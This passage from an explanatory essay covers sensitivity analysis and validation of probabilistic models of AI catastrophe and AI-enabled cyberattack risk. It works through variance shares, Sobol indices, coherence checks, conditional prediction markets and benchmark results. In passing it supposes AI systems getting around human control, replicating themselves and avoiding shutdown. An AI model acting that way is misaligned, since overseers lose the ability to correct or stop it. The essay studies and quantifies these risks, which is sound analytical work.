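| Susceptible system | +1.12 points | 71% |
| Opacity | +0.38 points | 8% |
| Viable design | +0.34 points | 7% |
| Feasible build | +0.34 points | 7% |
| System blindness | +0.13 points | 1% |
| All table entries together | | 7% |

The most important table entry, the 80% incentive to build an opaque AGI with all three dangerous features, accounts for less than 2% of the variance. b accounts for less than 1%, although its standard deviation is as large as its value. If the simulation redraws impossible values, as Pilditch's probably does, the share of the variance from a susceptible system falls to around 60%, which is still the largest by a wide margin.

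"Susceptible system" supplies 71% of the variance and "viable design" only 7%, because an error of 14 points is a much larger fraction of 20%, the estimate for "susceptible system", than of 65%, the estimate for "viable design". Pilditch expects a proposition with several children to matter more than one of its children, other things being equal. "Viable design" has four children and "susceptible system" has one, but a catastrophe requires both propositions to be true, so the number of children makes no difference here.

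The ranking therefore depends heavily on Pilditch's decision, made for convenience, to give all five priors the same standard deviation of 14.16 points. If the standard deviation for a susceptible system were instead the same fraction of its prior as for the two 65% priors, it would be 4.4 points. That prior's share would fall to 19%, and opacity would come first with 23%. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of importance stays the same when the inputs come from different sources. They say a stable order shows that a model is internally coherent, but not that it is accurate. Pilditch's network may fail even this test until experts have judged each range separately.

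The breakdown also leaves out every entry that Pilditch treats as certain. For example, the network assigns a 0% probability to an AGI having enough power if the system around it is not susceptible. Its slope is 6.3 points, more than for any prior except "susceptible system". Its share of the variance is zero only because Pilditch gave it no range. A modeller should look at the slopes of the "certain" entries too, and ask an expert about any that are steep.

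### Varying everything at once

One-at-a-time analysis can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In an example from Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli with two medical tests and a disease, raising the probability of a positive result on only one test hardly changes the probability of the disease, but raising it on both increases the probability of the disease steeply.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure importance while all the inputs vary. Each input xi has two:

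first-order index = Var(E[P | xi]) / Var(P)
total index = E[Var(P | all inputs except xi)] / Var(P)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from xi on its own. The total index also includes the share from xi's interactions with other inputs. If an input's total index is close to zero, a modeller can fix that input at any reasonable value.

In the earlier chain of two independent steps, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the result is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average result is 5% if the first step is 10%, and 45% if it is 90%. The variance of those two averages is 0.04 and the variance of the result is 0.1056, so the first step's first-order index is 0.04/0.1056, or 38%. The second step has the same index. The remaining 24% of the variance comes from their interaction, because changing one step moves the result much more when the other is high. Each step's total index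 includes this interaction, so it is 62%.

In Pilditch's network, interactions supply about 16% of the full variance:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible system | 59% | 73% |
| Opacity | 7% | 12% |

The total index for opacity is nearly twice its first-order index because hiding an AGI's dangers matters more when the surrounding system is susceptible. But varying all the inputs at once doesn't change which one ranks first.

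Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli calculated these indices for eight networks, including one based on a European survey about COVID-19. Averaged across repeated runs, interactions added at most 15 percentage points to any input's index. But in the COVID-19 network, the rankings of 55 uncertain entries by slope and by first-order index had a rank correlation of only 0.51. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up. They gave every entry the same variance and used an unconditional output, which is linear in each entry, so the first-order index should be proportional to the square of the slope and the two rankings should match. Their program represents each distribution by evenly spaced points, which may have distorted the most skewed ones. The case for total indices doesn't depend on this result, because slopes leave out interactions.

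Their method also requires independent inputs, which is often unrealistic for AI risk. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli's earlier *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2021) handles correlated inputs, but it measures the influence of evidence about the variables rather than of errors in the tables.

Sobol indices use only the variance, which a few extreme results can dominate. Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead:

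delta = ½ × average, over all values of xi, of ∫ |p(y) − p(y | xi)| dy

p(y) is the distribution of the output, and p(y | xi) is its distribution once xi is known. Delta is zero if learning xi would not change the distribution. In the two-step chain, the results 1%, 9% and 81% have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Learning that the first step is 10% changes these probabilities to 50%, 50% and 0%. The differences add up to 50 percentage points, and half of that is 25. The change is equally large if the first step is 90%, so delta is 0.25.

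### SaferAI's attribution results

Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four factors in SaferAI's nine cyberattack models: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All four contributed similar amounts to the spread in total risk, so a modeller who wanted to narrow that spread would have to improve the estimates of all four. In Pilditch's network, by contrast, one prior has clearly more influence than the others.

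They also asked which factors were responsible for the *increase* in risk due to AI. For this they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A modeller switches the factors one by one from their values without AI to their values with AI, and records how much each switch changes the result. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of switching. Because these models multiply their factors, Murray and colleagues used the logarithm of the risk. Each factor then contributes the same amount in any order:

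share of factor i = ln(gain i) / sum, over all factors, of |ln(gain)|

As an invented example, suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the attempts unchanged, raises the chance of success by half and raises the damage by a fifth. The risk is then 3.6 times as high, and the shares are 54% for attackers, 0% for attempts, 32% for the chance of success and 14% for damage.

No single factor had the most influence across all nine models. A factor could be crucial in one model and irrelevant or even negative in another, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most influential. When Murray and colleagues divided the chance of success into the steps of an attack, five steps, including getting into the victim's systems and running malicious code there, had more influence than the rest, though the pattern again varied between models.

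Some of the negative shares may be artefacts. For several scenarios, the simulated experts thought current AI would give attackers little help or even hinder them. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline had a long tail, the narrower range lowered the mean, so AI seemed to reduce the risk even when the experts thought it made little difference. In the model of espionage by the most capable attackers, all four factors fell in this way with the AI available at the time.

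The shares also don't show the size of the overall change, because their absolute values always add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers but halved the damage per attack, the shares would be 50% and −50%, even though the risk had not changed.

### Are rough numbers good enough?

Experiments on medical networks suggest that precise probabilities may matter surprisingly little. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013, originally 1996) describes tests on three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. The researchers added random errors separately to the priors of the diseases, the strengths of the links from causes to effects, and the leaks. They generated patients from a larger network, so they knew each patient's diseases, and measured the average probability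 that the noisy networks gave to the correct diagnosis.

Even at the lowest level of noise, an entry of 80% typically ended up between 29% and 98%. Yet performance fell only modestly across more than 290,000 runs. Errors in the link probabilities did the most harm. Henrion and colleagues conclude that modellers should worry more about including the right diseases, symptoms and connections than about exact numbers.

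Part of this robustness comes from how Henrion and colleagues measured performance, which was by the average probability a network gave to the correct diagnosis. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One network always gives 70%, while another gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random. Both score 58% on this measure. (The paper gives 56% because of a slip in its calculation.) By the Brier score, where lower is better, the first network scores 0.21 and the second 0.30. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy network can score better on their measure by departing from the right probabilities.

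The other main reason is that diagnosis usually ends near certainty. With every test result available, the undisturbed networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 98%, and moderate errors rarely overturn that much evidence. Chan and Darwiche explain this with a limit that holds for any network, as long as the variable whose entry changes has two states:

|change in log-odds of the output| ≤ |change in log-odds of the entry|

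A given change in log-odds moves a probability near 0% or 100% much less than one near 50%, so extreme outputs are stable in absolute terms. But small changes to extreme *entries* can have a large effect on outputs. In another version of the building example, people are reported leaving but there is no smoke, and the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 50%. Raising the prior for tampering from 2% to 3.6% increases that probability to 65%.

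The limit holds for Pilditch's network but is loose. Raising the prior for a susceptible system from 20% to 50% multiplies its odds by four, so the limit guarantees only that the new risk is between 0.4% and 6%. The full calculation gives 3.9%.

The medical results probably don't carry over to estimates of AI catastrophe. A doctor mainly needs to know which disease is most likely, but decisions about a rare catastrophe depend on how small the probability is. A risk of 1.58% looks stable in absolute terms because it is close to zero, and even the change to 3.9% is less than 2.5 percentage points. But that change makes the expected loss 2.5 times as large, which could decide whether an expensive safeguard is worthwhile.

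Errors in a long chain also behave differently in absolute and relative terms. If A affects C only through B, the slope of P(C) in the prior for A is

[P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

If the two differences are 60 and 50 points, an error of 10 points in the prior for A shrinks to 3 points in P(C). But if B is impossible without A, and C is impossible without B, doubling the prior for A also doubles P(C). Models of AI catastrophe consist largely of such necessary steps, so a proportional error in one estimate produces the same proportional error in the final probability.

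Henrion and colleagues warn that predictions may be more sensitive than diagnoses and that networks without noisy-OR rules may behave differently. They also note that they did not test systematic biases. This limitation may matter most for AI risk, where experts could all err in the same direction. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* concludes that such experiments do not establish how sensitive Bayesian networks are in general.

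### Changing the structure

Sensitivity analysis of the numbers assumes that the arrows are correct. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* invites readers to add or remove arrows and to build competing models. To test a structural change fairly, a modeller should keep the probabilities of the individual propositions the same wherever possible. Otherwise the test mixes the effect of changing the arrow with the effect of a new probability judgement, as happened when Pilditch added an incentive to the toy example.

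Here are four changes to the full network, including two from earlier calculations:

| Change | Risk in 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.58% |
| Remove the arrows from system blindness | 1.54% |
| Make control circumvention certain whenever goals are misaligned, and impossible otherwise | 2.3% |
| Treat a viable design and a feasible build as one proposition with a 65% prior | 2.4% |
| Remove all the arrows into the incentive | 2.4% |

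Removing system blindness hardly changes the risk, so a modeller could leave it out and make several fewer judgements. Without the arrows into the incentive, however, the incentive keeps its overall probability of 66% even when an AGI is visibly dangerous, and the risk rises by more than half. Making the second and third changes together raises the risk to 3.5%. Pilditch's published range doesn't reflect such changes, because every run of the simulation uses the same arrows.

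The structure also determines what a policy can achieve in the model. In Pilditch's network, making an AGI more transparent reduces the risk only because people who see the danger are less keen to build or deploy it. If the probability of opacity fell from 50% to 25%, the risk would fall to 0.9%. Without the arrows into the incentive, the same change would not affect the risk. The network has no arrow from opacity to misaligned goals, so it leaves out the possibility that researchers who understand an AGI could correct its goals. With that arrow, transparency could reduce the risk by more than the published network implies.

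Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing their results. If the results agree, confidence in them should increase, and if they differ, the modellers learn which assumptions cause the difference. But agreement is weak evidence when the models share sources. Pilditch's network borrows several numbers from Carlsmith, so an error in Carlsmith's estimates could affect both.

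Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to check the models against, so the weights would have to be judgements too. Averaging Carlsmith's 2021 figure of 5.1% and Pilditch's 1.58% with equal weights gives 3.3%, but the result would not show that the two models cover different scenarios.

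Jackson and colleagues point out that models can disagree about the level of risk and still agree about which measures would reduce it most. In Pilditch's network, halving the probability of a susceptible system lowers the risk to 0.8%, slightly better than halving opacity. Without the arrows into the incentive, halving susceptibility still halves the risk, from 2.4% to 1.2%, while halving opacity has no effect. Halving susceptibility is the best option in both versions, but someone dividing a budget would also need to know whether the second-best option is nearly as good or has no effect.

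## Checking estimates whose conditions may never occur

Sensitivity analysis shows which entries matter most, but not whether any of them is accurate. Weather forecasters can check their accuracy by counting how often it rained on the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A conditional forecast is harder to check, because nobody can score it unless its condition comes true.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q that B will happen if A does. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if A and B both happen, q² if A happens without B, and nothing if A does not happen. The expected penalty is

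P(A) × [P(B | A) × (1 − q)² + (1 − P(B | A)) × q²]

The expected penalty is lowest when q equals P(B | A), so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But if A is unlikely, a careless answer raises the expected penalty very little. In Pilditch's network, the 95% entry in the catastrophe table depends on five conditions that have only a 1.5% chance of all holding. If they do hold and the catastrophe follows, there may be no survivors to score the estimate.

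Even when a condition comes true, one outcome is weak evidence of whose estimate was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if someone builds an AGI, and another puts it at 20%. Someone then builds one, and no catastrophe follows. The first forecaster gave this outcome 95% and the second gave it 80%, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by only 54% to 46%. Some conditions also can't be observed. For example, an AGI that could get around human control but never tries looks the same as one that couldn't.

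### Do the answers fit together?

A modeller can test an expert's answers for coherence without waiting for any outcome. As in the toy network, P(B) has to be a weighted average:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

The modeller should ask for the four probabilities separately, preferably on different days, because an expert who sees them together can pass the test by doing the arithmetic. Let A be "someone builds an AGI by 2070" and B be "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070". Suppose an expert gives 40% for A, 20% for B given A, 1% for B without A (from less general AI systems), and 4% for B overall. The 4% lies between 1% and 20%, as it must. But the first three answers imply

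20% × 40% + 1% × 60% = 8.6%

which is more than twice the direct estimate. Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if the expert had rounded 37.5% up to 40%, 17.5% up to 20% and 0.5% up to 1%, the implied figure would be 6.9%.

Here is what each answer would have to become if the expert changed only that one:

| Answer | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| P(B) | 4% | 8.6% |
| P(B given A) | 20% | 8.5% |
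| P(A) | 40% | 15.8% |
| P(B given not A) | 1% | impossible (−6.7%) |

The arithmetic rules out the last repair but doesn't show which of the others is right. An expert who has quoted 4% for years without thinking about AGI in particular should probably abandon that figure. One who pictured a disaster as soon as they heard "AGI" should reconsider the 20%. Software could instead adjust all four answers slightly, but if only one of them is wrong, this makes the three good ones less accurate.

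Passing the test proves little about accuracy. An expert who answers 80% for A, 50% for B given A, 10% for B without A and 42% for B passes. An expert who answers 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.19% to the same questions also passes, though their estimates of B, the risk, differ by a factor of about 220.

### Questions that resolve sooner

The same equation applies when a forecaster updates an estimate. Let Q be a claim that will be settled by 2030, and B a catastrophe by 2100. The forecaster's current P(B) must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give B after learning whether Q is true. P(B | Q) and P(B | not Q) are therefore the forecaster's predictions of their own later estimate, and in 2030 others can check whether the forecaster updates as predicted.

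The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven AI specialists who were concerned about the risk spent eight weeks on it in 2023. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

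To compare questions, a researcher can calculate the value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects an answer to improve their accuracy. With the Brier score, it is

P(Q) × [P(B | Q) − P(B)]² + P(not Q) × [P(B | not Q) − P(B)]²

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20%, and expects to move to 26% if a certain dangerous ability appears by 2030 (40% likely) and to 16% if it doesn't. The value of learning whether the ability appears is the expected squared change in the forecast, 0.4 × 0.06² + 0.6 × 0.04² = 0.0024. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of P(B) × (1 − P(B)) = 0.16, where P(B) is the current 20% estimate, so the question about the ability is 1.5% as informative. A question about an event that would raise the forecast to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, is even less informative, at about 1% of the value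 of certainty.

For at least half of each group, the institute found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle. Even 5% represents a substantial change of mind. By the formula above, a question would score 5% if it were equally likely to move a forecaster from 20% to 29% or to 11%.

But a question can be informative for both sides without bringing them together. Here is an invented pair whose current estimates match the groups' final medians:

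| | Chance of the finding | Risk if found | Risk if not found | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two people's estimates is now about 20 points. If the true chance of the finding is 60%, the expected gap after 2030 is only half a point smaller. If it is 10%, the expected gap is 6 points smaller. Each person expects only the other's estimate to change on average. Any larger narrowing has to come from one of them being wrong about that chance. The institute was exploring a measure of this kind, which it calls "counterpart credences".

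In the actual study, one of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the median pair. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The small effect makes sense because little that happens by 2030 can distinguish between those dates.

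Asking several questions together might do better, but their effects do not simply add up. Evidence of power-seeking and evidence of self-replication would probably appear in the same futures, so the second would add less once the first was known. The institute did not ask how participants would react to combinations of answers.

The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) tried to find better questions. An expert names an early event that would change their estimate of the risk, then supposes that this event has happened and names a later one that would change the estimate again. The result is a simplified Bayesian network made of questions with clear answers. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the conditional forecasts needed to measure how informative the questions were. The average question due to resolve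 in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. This is good evidence for the interview method, but the questions may still be only slightly informative in absolute terms.

### Conditional prediction markets

A prediction market gives people a financial reason to forecast carefully. In a conditional market, a trader buys a contract that pays $1 if A and B both happen. If A does not happen, the market cancels the trade and returns the money. A trader who thinks B has a 30% chance given A should pay up to 30 cents, so the price is a rough estimate of P(B | A).

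Conditional prediction markets work poorly for catastrophes. If the condition is unlikely, traders tie up their money for years and will probably get it back, so they have little reason to research the question. A contract on human extinction is worse still, because the winners could never collect, so its price would be close to zero even if every trader expected extinction.

The price also describes what follows when traders *observe* A, which may differ from what follows when someone brings A about. Suppose a market estimates the risk of catastrophe with and without a strict AI law. The law halves the risk in every case, but a government is much more likely to pass it if AI looks dangerous:

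| | Probability | P(law) | Risk with law | Risk without law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks dangerous | 30% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| AI looks safe | 70% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

Well-informed traders would arrive at these prices:

P(catastrophe | law) = (24% × 5% + 7% × 0.5%) / 31% = 4.0%
P(catastrophe | no law) = (6% × 10% + 63% × 1%) / 69% = 1.8%

Passing the law whatever the circumstances would give a risk of 1.85%, compared with 3.7% if it were never passed. The traders are still right to put the risk more than twice as high if the law passes as if it doesn't, because its passing would mean that AI probably looked dangerous.

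The problem would disappear if a government announced that it would decide by lottery in 5% of cases, and the market cancelled all trades in the other 95%. The law's passage would then no longer be evidence of danger, and the prices would be 1.85% and 3.7%. Few governments would agree to this for an important law, and cancelling 95% of trades gives traders even less reason to research their trades.

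### Conditions that have since come true

Conditional estimates should be easiest to check when their conditions have already occurred. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. Most experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when the study came out.

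The experts' timing was therefore wrong, but their 1.5% estimate is still almost untestable. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 98.5% if that estimate is right and 99.7% if the risk never rose from 0.3%. The evidence would favour 0.3% by ten to one only after about 190 years without an epidemic.

SaferAI's estimates of cyberattack losses look easier to check, because cyberattacks are frequent. Murray and colleagues estimated the losses for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level was based on scores of 55% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5% on BountyBench, the set of real software flaws. The "saturated" level was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task on both.

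AI met the Cybench half of that condition within months. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges it was given, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the other five Cybench challenges for technical reasons, but considers the benchmark saturated.

Progress on BountyBench is harder to measure. The 12.5% comes from *BountyBench* (2025), in which the best AI agent detected 5 of 40 flaws. By February 2026, *Co-RedTeam* (2026) had raised the detection rate to 20% with a team of agents running on Gemini 3 Pro. The agents could exploit 65% of the flaws when told what they were. In July, *Antiproof* (2026) reported finding 44 of 46 flaws, or 96%, by combining GPT-5.5 with programs that scan code for suspicious patterns.

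The 20% and 96% scores are not directly comparable. *Antiproof* counts a flaw as found if one of the system's reports matches the known description, whereas BountyBench has its own test of success. The developers had also studied more than 400 past vulnerability reports from the projects in their evaluation, which may have helped. The 96% also doesn't account for false alarms. In a separate scan of 50 widely used projects, the system flagged 17,574 possible flaws and confirmed 510 of them with a working exploit. Without the scanning programs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 31 of the 46 flaws in half an hour per project. AI has probably come close to saturating BountyBench, but only with specialised tools and by a different measure.

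A high score does not fully satisfy SaferAI's condition, because the estimates are conditional on *attackers* having unrestricted access to such an AI. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly so they could secure their own software. Criminals may have other options, since *Antiproof* also found 42 of the 46 flaws with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, but nobody knows how many criminals use a comparable model.

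The available outcome data are inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious software flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These figures measure discoveries rather than attacks or losses, and they coincided with a programme in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use to find flaws. If the organisations fixed the flaws before criminals found them, the increase could mean lower losses.

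A useful comparison would need counts of attacks. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts' median estimates imply 12,000 attempts a year with AI that can do the hardest task, compared with 2,000 without AI. A sixfold increase should be visible even in poor data, but its absence would not refute the estimates if most attackers still lacked access to such AI. Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrations of a method, not as forecasts.

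### Backtests and experiments

In a backtest, a modeller enters the conditions of a past year and compares the model's output with what happened. For SaferAI's networks, this could mean entering the AI abilities of 2024 and comparing the calculated losses with the real ones. The modeller should check the output against records that didn't supply the inputs, or the model may match the past only because it was fitted to it.

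Jackson and colleagues report that such records are unreliable even for cyberattacks, because sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet, so the success rate of a particular step is especially hard to find. Attackers also increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, which makes it harder to find out what they can do without it.

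Backtests have two further problems for AI risk. If a language model estimates past losses, its training data may include reports of them, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. A backtest of an extinction model can only show that no extinction occurred, however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to run the test after an extinction.

Specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on what should replace these tests. Showing that a model is valid requires comparing it with outcomes, but the model is built to prevent those outcomes. One of the specialists' more practical suggestions is to test parts of a model with uplift studies in which the experimenter gives AI to a random half of the participants, so nobody has to wait for the condition "the attacker has AI" to come true. Random assignment also ensures that the result reflects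 the effect of the AI and not the kind of person who chooses to use it.

Such a trial needs more participants when the predicted effect is smaller. In SaferAI's pilot study on malware, the chance of success was 25% without AI, and the experts' combined estimates with AI went up to 65%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 20 people in each group to distinguish 65% from 25%, and about 325 in each to distinguish 35% from 25%. The modeller also has to write down the prediction before seeing the results. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial with the model's estimate first and only then using the data to improve the model.

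They also recommend recording the assumptions behind every number, the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it. Workshop participants generally thought that a fixed schedule of updates was not enough, and that important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should also prompt one. For example, SaferAI's "state of the art" level described the AI of October 2025, and six months later the Cybench score behind it had risen from 55% to 100%. An annual review would not have caught this for another six months. The assumption that defences stay the same would also need review, because software companies were already using Mythos Preview to find and fix their own flaws.
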